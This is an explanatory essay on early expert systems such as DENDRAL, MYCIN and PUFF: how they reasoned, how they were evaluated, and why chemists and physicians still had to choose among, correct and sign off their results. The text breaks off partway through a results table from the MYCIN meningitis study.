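# Why early expert systems still needed specialists to interpret and finalise their results

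## What expert systems were and what they left to people

An expert system was a computer program that solved problems in one field by applying knowledge that its builders had taken from human experts and stored in explicit form. Researchers, many of them at Stanford University, built the first such programs between 1965 and the early 1980s. Four of the best known are DENDRAL, which worked out possible structures for unknown organic molecules; MYCIN, which advised physicians on antibiotics; INTERNIST-1, which produced diagnoses across internal medicine; and PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests. Each did part of the analysis that a chemist or physician would otherwise have done, but a person still had to finalise its output before others could act on it. Finalising could mean selecting one of several answers, correcting an answer, completing it or signing it.

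The programme of *A Symposium Celebrating the 25th Anniversary of the DENDRAL Project* (1990) dates DENDRAL from 1965. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, began it to study how a program might form hypotheses from laboratory data. Stanford physicians and computer scientists started work on MYCIN around 1972 and applied for their first grant in October 1973. The phrase "expert system" came into general use only around 1975, after work on both programs had begun. In his *Foreword* to the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, the computer scientist Allen Newell called MYCIN the granddaddy of expert systems, though he acknowledged that the group itself preferred to give DENDRAL that place. INTERNIST-1 was developed at the University of Pittsburgh during the 1970s. PUFF went into daily service at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco in 1979 and had interpreted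 more than 4,000 cases by the time Aikins, Kunz and colleagues described it in *PUFF* (1983).

### A knowledge base and a program that applies it

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the example of a safe with three dials to explain what was new about such programs. An algorithm for opening the safe tries every combination and must eventually succeed. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as listening for the tumblers to drop, which is usually much faster but can fail. MYCIN's builders argued that few problems in medicine have algorithmic solutions that are both practical and valid, so physicians reason with rules of thumb alongside settled physiology, and a program meant to help them would have to do the same. Even when such a program ran exactly as intended, its answer was not guaranteed to be correct, which was already a reason for someone to check it.

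The same builders wanted an expert system to solve problems at the level of an expert, reason in a way that a person could understand, and be flexible enough to take in new knowledge easily. To achieve this, they separated the knowledge base, which held the facts and associations of the field, from the inference engine, which applied them to the case at hand. A user interface took in the description of the case and presented the advice. This separation let the builders change what the system knew about medicine without rewriting the inference engine. They could even remove the medical knowledge altogether. PUFF, for example, began as MYCIN's inference engine with a new knowledge base about lungs.

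MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of production rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The original version had about 200 of them and the number later grew to about 500. William van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints a simple one, RULE036, which in slightly plainer English runs:

> If the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.

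Gram-negative refers to the result of a staining test, anaerobic means that the organism grows without oxygen, and bacteroides is a group of bacteria. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism definitely, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long for treatment. The rule is useful because it relies on staining, shape and growth, which are known earlier.

Suppose a laboratory has grown an organism from a patient's blood and reported only that it is a gram-negative rod. The program's goal is to identify the organism, so it retrieves the rules that draw conclusions about identity, including RULE036, and compares their conditions with the facts on file. The first two conditions of RULE036 hold, but the facts on file don't settle the third, that the organism is anaerobic. The program therefore makes settling it a new goal and tries any rules that could do so.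 If they fail, it prints a question for the physician. If the physician answers that the organism is anaerobic, the rule fires and the program records bacteroides as a possible identity, with the number 0.6 attached. If the physician does not know, the program skips the rule and tries the next. Working back from a goal to the facts that would support it is called backward chaining.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports or counts against a conclusion. If the user is unsure of one of the facts, the whole premise is only as certain as its least certain condition, and the conclusion comes out weaker than 0.6. Other rules add evidence for other organisms. In one exchange that van Melle reproduces, the program had eight candidates for a single organism, led by *E. coli* at 0.74 and bacteroides at 0.7. Certainty factors are not probabilities,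 so the figures for competing identities can add up to more than 1, as these two do. A rule can therefore fire as intended and still leave the organism's identity undecided.

### Programs that did not run on rules

Some expert systems worked without production rules, although the two have become closely associated. INTERNIST-1, for example, stored profiles of diseases and ranked the candidates by score. Even in the DENDRAL programs that used rules, the code for creating and applying them was often a small part of the whole.

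Outside the Stanford circle, most work on computer diagnosis was statistical. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 58 diagnostic programs that researchers had tested on cases, and found that 60% of them used Bayes' theorem. In the form that applies to diagnosis, the theorem is

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / P(S)

where D is a disease and S is everything known about the patient's symptoms, signs and test results. To take invented figures: if 10% of patients with a certain complaint have the disease, 80% of those who have it show these findings, and 20% of all patients with the complaint show them, then the probability of disease given the findings is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2, or 40%. Nothing here resembles a chain of reasoning, and Rogers and colleagues accordingly separated such "statistical" methods from "logical" ones that proceed by steps of the kind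 "if A, then B".

Expert systems and Bayesian programs differ less than they seem to. *Details of the Consultation System*, by MYCIN's designers, notes that anyone can rewrite a conditional probability as a rule: if the evidence is present, conclude the hypothesis with probability X. The definition above distinguishes expert systems by the source of their knowledge. A Bayesian program that took its figures from hospital records would not qualify, but one that took them from physicians' estimates would come close.

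The source of a program's figures could affect its accuracy. Rogers and colleagues describe two studies that kept the method the same and changed only the source. In one, by Leaper and others, the program was 91.1% accurate with figures from medical records and 82.2% accurate with physicians' estimates. In the other, by Birk and others, the accuracies were 84% and less than 70%, respectively. A third study, by Gustafson and others, found that estimates did as well as records and cost less to collect, so the evidence was mixed. Still, the first two studies suggest that information could be lost when experts put what they knew into a form that a program could use, before the program was applied to any new patients.

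The programs were also limited in range. Most of the 58 chose among a narrow group of diseases, and only two attempted a wide range. Accuracy depended heavily on which diseases were included. Programs using Bayes' theorem scored from 57% when distinguishing asthma, two forms of bronchitis and emphysema to 100% when diagnosing gastric ulcers. A high score is therefore little guide to how a program would do with a patient whose disease was not on its list.

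### The people around the program

An expert system involved people in at least four roles. The contributing expert supplied the knowledge. A programmer, whom the Stanford group called a knowledge engineer, put it into the form the program required. The user ran the program or received its output. Someone also took responsibility for the result by writing the prescription or signing the report. One person could hold more than one of these roles, and the overlap varied between systems.

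MYCIN's contributing experts were Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student with training in computer science, turned the rules they stated at each meeting into a working prototype and showed them the consequences. According to van Melle, an expert ordinarily gave a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer converted it into code. Experts new to the system had trouble with backward chaining, although some came to feel that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

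In the builders' model, engineers help experts build a system that others later use for advice. MYCIN was intended for physicians without specialist training in infectious disease, and was to stand in for a specialist they could not reach. There was evidence that they needed one. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, in which a panel of expert physicians and pharmacists assessed the antibiotic treatment of 340 hospital patients. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

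DENDRAL's users were research chemists, specialists in the program's own field, who wanted help working out the structure of an unidentified compound. PUFF drafted reports for the lung specialist who would otherwise have dictated them. It does not fit the model of engineers, experts and "others", because the hospital whose physicians supplied the criteria for its rules also used its reports.

Rogers and colleagues, who worked at a US Navy medical laboratory, wrote their review with another user in mind, the hospital corpsman on a submarine. The corpsman has less training than a physician, but he is the only person aboard with any medical training and is solely responsible for each case. He also gets little practice with serious disease because the crew is young and healthy.

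The value of having a specialist check the output therefore depended on which specialist did it, and some users had no specialist at all. A lung physician reading a draft from PUFF could compare it with what he would have dictated himself. A general physician who used MYCIN because no infectious-disease expert was available had much less to compare its advice with, and the corpsman had even less. The users who stood to gain most from a program's expertise seem to have been the least able to notice when it was wrong.

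### Consultation, assistant, interpreter

These programs also differed in how much of the user's time they took, and at what point they took it.

MYCIN worked as a consultation in which the program printed questions and the physician typed answers, such as the patient's age and sex, the site of a culture, and the stain and shape of an organism. The physician could reply "unknown", or attach a number to an answer to show doubt. The program reasoned only from what the physician had observed, judged relevant and typed in. In van Melle's sample case, after about fifty questions, it listed four possible identities for the organism and recommended one drug, gentamicin, that covered all four. It calculated the dose from the patient's weight. It also printed a comment that the dose should change in renal failure, but left that adjustment to the physician.

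By the mid-1970s, the DENDRAL programs were more like interactive assistants. The chemist entered what was already known about a molecule, and the program generated structures that fitted. The chemist then examined the structures and added further constraints, and this cycle repeated until the chemist decided to stop.

The version of PUFF that the hospital used asked its users no questions. It took the laboratory's measurements of lung volume, air flow and gas exchange, which were already stored in a computer, and printed an interpretation and a diagnosis. An earlier version had questioned the user, as MYCIN did, but Aikins and colleagues considered it inefficient and somewhat impractical for a hospital, so the team rewrote the rules as a program that ran without user input. That decision probably contributed a good deal to PUFF's success. PUFF was one of only two programs from the first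 decade of research on AI in medicine to reach routine use, and neither required a physician to ask for advice.

Although physicians no longer conversed with the system, a lung specialist still read each draft report, edited it where necessary and passed it on for a physician's signature. The builders had expected this and wrote that the staff's expertise would still be necessary to verify the output, handle unexpectedly complex cases and correct interpretations that seemed inaccurate. About 85% of the reports were passed on unchanged. Most of the others needed only an added remark comparing the results with the patient's earlier visits, because the knowledge base could not represent more than one visit.

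In those reports the gap is small and anyone can identify it. It is harder to identify when the output is a list of molecules that all fit the data, or a prescription that another specialist would have written differently. What was missing from each program's output when it stopped?

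## Choosing among candidate molecules: DENDRAL

DENDRAL usually ended with a list of molecules that fitted the formula, the spectrum and any other information the chemist had entered. Only some versions ranked the list. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), who include both of the project's founders, acknowledge in their retrospective *DENDRAL* that the list would ideally have had one entry but often had more. They thought that if the list was short enough to read through, the chemist's judgment and intuition might sometimes be enough "to make a good guess".

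### What a mass spectrum records

Chemists use the term structure elucidation for working out which atoms in a molecule bond to which. The formula alone is not enough to determine this, because compounds with the same formula can have different arrangements of atoms. Such compounds are called isomers. *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* (Lederberg, 1990) gives ethanol and methyl ether as a simple example. Both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so both have a mass of 46.041866 units, but ethanol is the alcohol in drinks and methyl ether is a gas.

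A mass spectrometer gives indirect evidence of how a molecule's atoms are arranged. It bombards a sample with electrons, which split the molecules and leave many of the pieces with an electric charge. An electric field accelerates the charged pieces and a magnetic field bends their paths. The paths of lighter pieces bend more, so the instrument can sort the pieces by mass. The resulting spectrum lists the masses and the relative abundance of each. It carries information about structure because molecules do not break at random. For example, single bonds generally break more readily than double bonds, and a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen usually comes away with its oxygen.

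Working back from the pieces to the molecule is hard. Early instruments measured mass only to the nearest whole unit, and hundreds of formulas can share a mass such as 718. High-resolution instruments can often fix the formula, but not how the atoms are arranged. Several different breaks can produce the same peak, and one kind of break can happen at several places in the same molecule. The spectrum also depends little on the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Chemists could predict, at least roughly, how a known structure would break, but they had no way to calculate an unknown structure from its spectrum.

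Lederberg describes the full spectrum as often a distinctive fingerprint of one isomer, but it can identify a compound only if there is a reference spectrum to match it against. He was working on instruments that would look for life on Mars, where a mass spectrometer might detect compounds that no library on Earth had catalogued. To identify those, a program would have to construct the possible molecules itself.

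### Plan, generate and test

"DENDRAL" is short for "dendritic algorithm", Lederberg's procedure for listing every way of joining a given set of atoms. Each kind of atom forms a fixed number of bonds (hydrogen one, oxygen two, nitrogen three, carbon four), and the procedure generates all the arrangements that fit those numbers. The first version handled only molecules without rings. The group proved mathematically that the later version, which also handled rings, generated every possible structure exactly once. Chemists could use this algorithm through CONGEN, a self-contained program whose name is short for "constrained generation".

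A complete list of candidates is usually far too long to be useful, so other programs ran before and after the generator to shorten it. First, a planning program searched the spectrum for evidence of particular fragments. Fragments that the molecule had to contain went on a list called GOODLIST, and those it could not contain went on BADLIST. The generator then produced only structures that satisfied both lists. Afterwards, a testing program predicted each candidate's spectrum by applying rules for how such a structure breaks, first to the whole molecule and then to the pieces. MSPRUNE removed candidates whose predictions fitted the measured spectrum badly, and MSRANK ranked the rest by fit. The group could not move all of this testing into the planning stage, because many of the rules apply only to a complete molecule.

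A small case, worked by hand as an illustration, shows the procedure. Suppose that the formula is C4H10O. If mirror images count as one structure, there are seven isomers, all with a mass of 74:

| Isomer | Arrangement | Hydroxyl group (OH)? | Methyl group (CH3) on the oxygen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-butanol | CH3–CH2–CH2–CH2–OH | yes | no |
| 2-butanol | CH3–CH2–CH(OH)–CH3 | yes | no |
| isobutanol | (CH3)2CH–CH2–OH | yes | no |
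| tert-butanol | (CH3)3C–OH | yes | no |
| diethyl ether | CH3–CH2–O–CH2–CH3 | no | no |
| methyl propyl ether | CH3–O–CH2–CH2–CH3 | no | yes |
| methyl isopropyl ether | CH3–O–CH(CH3)2 | no | yes |

If the chemist has evidence that the molecule contains no hydroxyl group, that fragment goes on BADLIST and only the three ethers remain. If a further measurement shows that there is no methyl group on the oxygen, only diethyl ether remains.

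Suppose that the second measurement is missing and the chemist has to rely on predicted spectra. A standard rule is that ethers tend to break one bond beyond the carbon that holds the oxygen. Diethyl ether would then lose a methyl group, of mass 15, and leave a fragment of mass 59. Methyl propyl ether would lose a larger group, of mass 29, and leave a fragment of mass 45. Methyl isopropyl ether, however, would also lose a methyl group and leave a fragment of mass 59. A strong peak at 59 therefore counts against methyl propyl ether but doesn't distinguish between the other two. More rules or another instrument might distinguish them.

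Larger molecules have far more possible structures. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, Buchs, Delfino and colleagues applied DENDRAL to saturated amines, a family of nitrogen compounds that has four isomers with three carbon atoms and 14,715,813 with twenty. The program started with 31 possible fragments around the nitrogen atom on GOODLIST and removed each one that failed a test. A fragment failed if it needed more carbon atoms than the formula contained, or if it should have produced a characteristic set of strong peaks that the spectrum lacked. The generator then needed to build molecules only around the remaining fragments. For this family, the team put all its knowledge of mass spectrometry into the planning stage and left out the prediction of spectra.

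The team tried the program on 91 amine spectra, and the correct structure was on the final list every time. For one compound, tri-n-hexylamine, the formula allows 2,156,010 isomers, and the program reduced them to 240 using the mass spectrum alone. Only the correct structure remained after the team added data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows, among other things, how many methyl groups a molecule has and where some of them are.

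This is a strong result for exhaustive search, although the 91 spectra may not have been a fully independent test. Buchs and colleagues mention adding one rule for special cases among the smaller amines they used as examples. The last step, from 240 candidates to one, also relied on NMR data from a second instrument, and such data accompanied only 37 of the 91 spectra. When the team presented the work, a chemist from the Max Planck Institute in Mülheim objected that one often cannot get an NMR spectrum for compounds from a complex mixture, because the separation yields too little material. Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, replied that the program did not require one. That was true, but a chemist without one could be left with a list as long as the 240.

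### What the chemist supplied

Chemists almost always know where a sample came from and how they extracted it before they put it in an instrument, and this often suggests what it contains. They may also have infrared, ultraviolet or NMR spectra. Later versions of DENDRAL could draw some conclusions from such data automatically. In CONGEN, the chemist interpreted the data and typed in the conclusions as constraints.

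Lindsay and colleagues reproduce a session that shows how much a chemist might have to contribute. The chemist supplied the compound's formula, C12H14O, and nine further statements about it. For example, the compound contains a ring of five carbon atoms, one of which has a double bond to oxygen, and three hydrogen atoms sit on the carbons next to that one. It also has two carbon–carbon double bonds and no methyl groups. To save work, CONGEN first treated the ring and each double bond as single building blocks, and found 18 ways of putting the blocks together. It then expanded the blocks back into atoms. The number of structures rose to 29 when it expanded the ring and to 47 when it expanded the double bonds, because a block can often fit into the same place in more than one way. The chemist had provided ten pieces of information and still had 47 molecules to choose from.

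One of the ten constraints, that the molecule had no rings of three or four atoms, was assumed rather than measured. Chemists often make such assumptions and are usually right. CONGEN's algorithm was proved to list every structure that fit the constraints, but the proof could not guarantee that the constraints themselves were correct, including any that a chemist had inferred from an infrared spectrum. If one was wrong, the true structure would be missing from the list, and the remaining structures might still look perfectly reasonable.

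Stating the constraints also took some skill. A chemist might have evidence for two fragments without knowing whether they shared any atoms. CONGEN required fragments that did not overlap, so the chemist had to choose smaller ones or set up each possible overlap as a separate problem. A later program, GENOA, handled the overlaps automatically. It also let the chemist look at partly built structures and add constraints along the way.

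The planning program for more complicated families, such as steroids, needed the chemist to define the skeleton that all members of the family share and list the places where it was likely to break. The program then worked out where the remaining atoms were attached. For instance, if the molecule has one oxygen atom more than the bare skeleton, any piece carrying that atom will be 16 units heavier. A single break shows only which side the oxygen is on. Several breaks together narrow down its position but may not determine it exactly.

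When several candidates remained, the chemist had to find an experiment that would tell them apart. A program called REACT could help by predicting the products each candidate would form in a given reaction. If the predicted products differed, running the reaction could distinguish the candidates. But the chemist had to judge which reaction was worth trying with the material available, and then carry it out. In the mid-1970s, the chemist L. Minale in Naples worked with the Stanford group on an unusual lipid from a bacterium that lives at high temperatures. CONGEN reduced the possibilities to five structures, several of which no one had considered before. The next step was laboratory work to distinguish them.

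### What its builders claimed

In 1978 Buchanan and Feigenbaum claimed three main successes for the programs. The programs interpreted spectra about as well as experts within a few limited families of compounds. They did better than experts on unseparated mixtures of steroids. CONGEN had also found plausible alternatives to published structures.

In a mixture, any peak may come from any of the compounds present, so an analyst has to track many combinations of compound, break and attached atoms. Lindsay and colleagues say that the record-keeping and cross-checking were too much for anyone to do thoroughly by hand, while the planning program correctly identified the number and structure of the estrogens in a mixture. The program's advantage therefore seems to have been in bookkeeping, since the chemists had supplied the rules for how estrogens break and could have stated them without it.

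A plausible alternative to a published structure shows that the evidence given for that structure did not rule out every other possibility, although the published structure may still be correct. A person working by hand can easily miss such alternatives, because people tend to think of structures that resemble molecules they already know. CONGEN also listed unfamiliar ones.

### Gray's critique

Neil Gray, a chemist, had co-written papers with the Stanford group on GENOA and on ranking candidates by their predicted spectra. In *Dendral and Meta-Dendral: The Myth and the Reality* (1987), he argued that the project had never achieved its original aim of giving organic chemists a tool they could use routinely.

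One of his objections, he wrote, was that structure elucidation ultimately requires proof, which generating and ranking candidates does not provide. Chemists obtained proof from X-ray crystallography, which locates the atoms in a crystal, or from newer NMR techniques that trace the molecule's skeleton. The ether example shows why he was right. A ranking compares how well each candidate's predicted spectrum agrees with the measured one. It depends on incomplete rules of fragmentation, and two different molecules may fit about equally well. Ranking first is a reason to test a structure next, but even a candidate far ahead of the others may be wrong, because a mistaken constraint may have removed the right structure from the list.

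Gray also objected to two comparisons between the programs and people. In one, graduate students and DENDRAL had to identify a structure from its formula and mass spectrum alone. In the other, postdoctoral researchers had to list the possible structures for a formula, and did worse than the generator. Gray thought neither task was realistic. Chemists normally interpret a spectrum knowing a good deal about where the compound came from and how they isolated it, and they assemble molecules from a few distinct fragments rather than from a large number of identical atoms. The first comparison was a fair test of reading spectra, but it could not show that a chemist was unnecessary, because it withheld most of what a chemist would have added to the program's output.

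He did not accuse the original reports of dishonesty. They were written for readers who knew the field and would recognise the tasks as a small part of the whole. But others repeated the results without that background, until DENDRAL gained a reputation for greater expertise than postdoctoral scientists. Buchanan and Feigenbaum made considerably narrower claims in 1978, so much of the critique applies better to later writers' claims about DENDRAL than to those of its builders.

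### How much chemists used it

Gray also noted that the programs were little used. CONGEN had been available for years over a computer network, but an attempt to trace publications that cited its use found only about eight. A company sold GENOA and its companion program for three-dimensional structures, without much success. He thought this was because the problem the programs solved did not arise very often. Chemists commonly need to know what kind of substance a pollutant is, but for that they do not need its exact structure. A graduate student working on natural products spends most of the time isolating compounds and recognising known ones, and meets perhaps three or four new ones a year. Working out the new structures is the most enjoyable part of the job, so the student is unlikely to want to give it to a computer. Biochemistry also usually restricts the possible skeletons so much that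 there is no need to consider hundreds of candidates.

The paper caused some alarm at Stanford before it appeared. A new journal, *Chemometrics and Intelligent Laboratory Systems*, had asked a chemistry professor there to review it, evidently Carl Djerassi, the project's senior mass spectrometrist. In a memorandum of 3 December 1987, he called its conclusions "quite devastating" and asked which of three colleagues, including Feigenbaum and Lederberg, would referee it. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg (1988) replied in the same journal with *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs: Myth or Mythunderstanding?* According to the 1993 retrospective, chemists other than the developers used DENDRAL in their own research.

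This last claim is true, and compatible with most of what Gray wrote. In 1976 four groups of chemists outside Stanford were using CONGEN regularly. Some outside users worked for drug and chemical companies, which have little reason to publish how they identified a compound, so a count of citations probably understates the use. Yet these companies' use of the program supports Gray's explanation. The group at Ciba-Geigy kept CONGEN for its most demanding problems and did not consider itself a heavy user. Access was also an obstacle. The shared computer became so slow during the day that the group sometimes logged off and waited for the next morning, and Eli Lilly held back because it worried about security. Better computers would presumably have led to more use, but would not have made new structures more common.

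Gray is therefore more convincing on routine use. There is also good evidence that DENDRAL could do what its builders described, at least for the families of compounds on which they tested it. The planning program mainly assumed that the attached atoms do not much alter the way the skeleton breaks. Gray accepted that this held for simply substituted estrogens but doubted that it would hold for many other families. He also credited the project with advances in the mathematics of molecular structures and with changing how people thought about what computers could do.

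Gray was harsher about Meta-DENDRAL, which tried to reduce the human contribution at an earlier stage. Experts had to supply the rules of fragmentation, which was slow work, so Meta-DENDRAL tried to infer them from molecules whose structures and spectra were both known. Gray objected that the rules applied only within well-defined families of compounds, and that the way the program selected them made them less useful. It favoured processes supported by evidence from across the example compounds. A process that most members of a family undergo is a reliable rule, but it predicts much the same peaks for every candidate in that family and so does little to distinguish them. He judged that the program never produced new knowledge. That may be too strong, since the Stanford group published its work on rule formation in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976, although publication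 does not show that the rules were much help in choosing between candidates.

Gray also considered CONGEN, GENOA and the program for three-dimensional structures the most practical parts of DENDRAL, but said that they contained essentially no artificial intelligence. CONGEN's completeness came from mathematics, and users supplied most of the chemical knowledge when they ran it, so by itself it hardly qualifies as an expert system. The part of the project that outsiders adopted therefore left the expert judgment to the chemist.

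Some chemists at Ciba-Geigy and Abbott Laboratories reversed the expected order of work by first proposing a structure from their own analysis, then running CONGEN to see whether they had overlooked any others that fitted the same evidence. An exhaustive list suited this purpose even if it was unranked. The chemist could be more confident in the proposal if the list contained no plausible alternative, and if it did contain one, there was often another experiment that could help decide between them. H. M. Fales of the National Heart and Lung Institute found that CONGEN produced plenty of useful ideas about a compound known to cause tumours, but by then X-ray crystallography had already settled its structure.

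## Advice on treatment where experts disagreed: MYCIN

Unlike a chemist, who could look for an experiment to decide between several candidate structures, a physician treating a severe infection had to prescribe before the laboratory identified the organism. Even afterwards, specialists might disagree about whether the prescription was good. In a blinded study published in 1979, outside experts accepted MYCIN's prescriptions at least as often as those of Stanford's own specialists. MYCIN still never entered routine use, so poor accuracy cannot fully explain why physicians continued to make the decision themselves.

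### From questions to a list of organisms

The patient in van Melle's sample consultation is Fred Braun, a 55-year-old man with an organism growing in a blood culture. His physician has not yet identified it, but enters the first test results, which show a gram-negative rod with tapered ends. When the program later prints a question about where the organism entered the body, the physician answers that it came from the gut, with a certainty of 6 out of 10. A rule worth 0.8 that relied on this answer would contribute only 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The physician also reports that Braun has a fever, has no burns, and is not a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences are weakened by a condition such as alcoholism or sickle-cell disease.

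Backward chaining can lead to questions that seem remote from the patient's treatment. In another of van Melle's examples, the program must establish which organisms require treatment before it can choose a therapy. An organism does if it is causing significant disease. There is strong evidence of that (0.9) if the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood, and is not a contaminant. One sign of a contaminant (0.4) is a gram-positive organism in a blood culture to which the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. The program therefore prints a question about penicillinase, and the physician can type WHY to see the rule behind it.

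Often more than one rule supports the same organism. The program then combines their certainty factors two at a time. If both are positive, the formula is

CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

Two rules worth 0.4 and 0.3 therefore give 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.58. The first rule leaves the total 0.6 short of certainty, and the second closes 30% of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can approach 1 but never pass it.

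Evidence against an organism caused more trouble. At first the program kept one total for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against, and subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, gives an example in which eight or nine supporting rules bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single contrary rule worth 0.8 cuts the result to 0.199. The program required 0.2 before it would act on a conclusion, so one finding could eliminate an organism that eight or nine others supported. The old formula had occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions, so in about 1977 the group changed how it handled conflicting evidence. The new formula divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which in this example gives 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99.

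The 0.2 threshold was a practical choice, because a very sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease. Without it, the program would have asked about all of them and tried to treat most. Two rules worth 0.1 each, for example, combine to only 0.19, which was not enough to put an organism on the list.

### Why 0.58 is not a 58% chance

A certainty factor expresses how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a conclusion. MYCIN's builders asked their experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew the rule's conditions held. The answer does not include how likely the conclusion was to begin with.

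*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) shows how to convert between certainty factors and likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio, λ, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. For evidence in favour, a certainty factor can stand for (λ − 1)/λ, so 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.67 and 0.3 to about 1.43. Under Bayes' theorem, the ratios of independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied, which gives 2.38 here, or a certainty factor of 0.58. The formula for combining two rules therefore agrees exactly with Bayes' theorem when the pieces of evidence are independent. But calculating the probability of a hypothesis also requires knowing how probable it was before the evidence was considered. Evidence worth 0.58 raises an organism's probability to about 70% if it causes half of all such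 infections, but only to about 21% if it causes a tenth of them.

The independence condition is demanding. In Heckerman's example, someone hears on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands have died in the Chernobyl disaster. They should be less convinced after learning that all three reports came from one source, but the certainty-factor formula gives the same total either way. In MYCIN's field, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so a program that counts each in full will exaggerate the evidence. Under the formula, ten rules worth 0.3 each combine to 0.97, even if all ten reflect a single clue.

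MYCIN's builders deliberately included overlapping rules so that a consultation would not fail because one or two facts were missing. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, they relied on the physicians who wrote the rules to notice overlaps and set the certainty factors to account for them. They also conceded that their attempt to justify these factors with probability theory was flawed.

The certainty factors also reflected how dangerous an organism was, as well as the evidence for it. *Pseudomonas* is an aggressive bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Several other organisms can infect a burned patient, but the experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in the rules so that the program would not miss it. The builders eventually came to see certainty factors as measuring how important it was to act on a conclusion. This makes sense for treatment, since a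 physician may well want to cover an unlikely organism that would be fatal if untreated. But the physician could not tell from the number whether an organism was listed because it was likely or because it was dangerous.

The weaknesses of certainty factors probably mattered less in practice than the theory suggests. William Clancey, a student on the project, and his colleague Cooper replaced the factors with coarser ones and found that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed. Experts writing rules needed only four or five levels of strength, so they did not have to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8. The program used the numbers to separate a group of leading organisms from the rest, then tried to treat the whole group. The weaknesses would have been much more serious if it had needed to name the single most likely organism. Edward Shortliffe, who had devised the method, later set out its limitations. *From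 Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and Shortliffe, recommended a successor that represents how facts depend on one another and follows probability theory.

### From organisms to drugs

For Braun, the program listed *E. coli*, *Klebsiella*, *Enterobacter* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The list included very likely organisms, and less likely ones that would significantly affect the choice of drug if present. The next step was to find the fewest drugs that would deal with all of them.

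Two rules in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* illustrate how this worked. One proposes five drugs for bacteroides, in order of preference: clindamycin and chloramphenicol (both 0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27). The other excludes five drugs, including clindamycin and erythromycin, if the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A patient with bacteroides in the blood could therefore receive clindamycin, but if the same organism had caused meningitis, chloramphenicol would be the first choice. The program also checked for reasons not to give a drug to a particular patient, such as pregnancy, liver disease or age. Choosing the best combination involved too many comparisons to express conveniently as rules, so the group wrote separate procedures for it.

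By this point the result depended on many judgments the physician had made. One question was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". The physician had to decide what that meant, and the rules depended on the expert who wrote them having meant the same thing. The physician could type a question mark to see a clarification, if the expert had provided one. The program also had little protection against wrong answers. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told it, out of mischief, that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted this. No physician would make that mistake, but the program would have accepted a plausible error in reading a stain just as easily and produced a plausible prescription.

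### Asking experts to mark the advice

The group reported its first formal test in Shortliffe's 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious-disease division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia, an infection of the blood. Their approval rate was just under 75%. The builders had hoped for more, and thought a majority of experts should approve of the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients.

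They tried again in the mid-1970s, with a better knowledge base and ten evaluators, half of them from outside Stanford. This time the evaluators received copies of the patients' charts and a small fee, although some still took more than a year to return the forms. The approval rate was again about 75%.

That figure was hard to interpret for two reasons. Nobody knew how often the same evaluators would have approved of a human specialist's advice. The evaluators also knew they were assessing a computer, and *The Problem of Evaluation*, which describes all three of the group's studies, notes signs that they held it to different and perhaps stricter standards. One evaluator objected that the computer could not tell how sick the patient was, and that one would have to see such a patient to judge.

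The builders took this comment as evidence of bias about the proper place of computers in medicine. They may have been right, but the objection is also reasonable, since a physician at the bedside would notice things that MYCIN's questions didn't cover.

### The meningitis study

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a study of ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked, or what information it held on meningitis, chose them from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, but no more than three viral cases. A written summary of each case covered the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course until treatment began.

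Ten "prescribers" then supplied a treatment for each case. They were MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a physician still in training), a medical student, and the physicians who had treated the patient. None of the eight people at Stanford had worked on MYCIN. They could consult any books and had no time limit.

The 100 prescriptions went to eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis. The researchers put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not mention that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, each evaluator wrote down his own treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With eight evaluators and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

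| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases with approval from at least five evaluators (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism was not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
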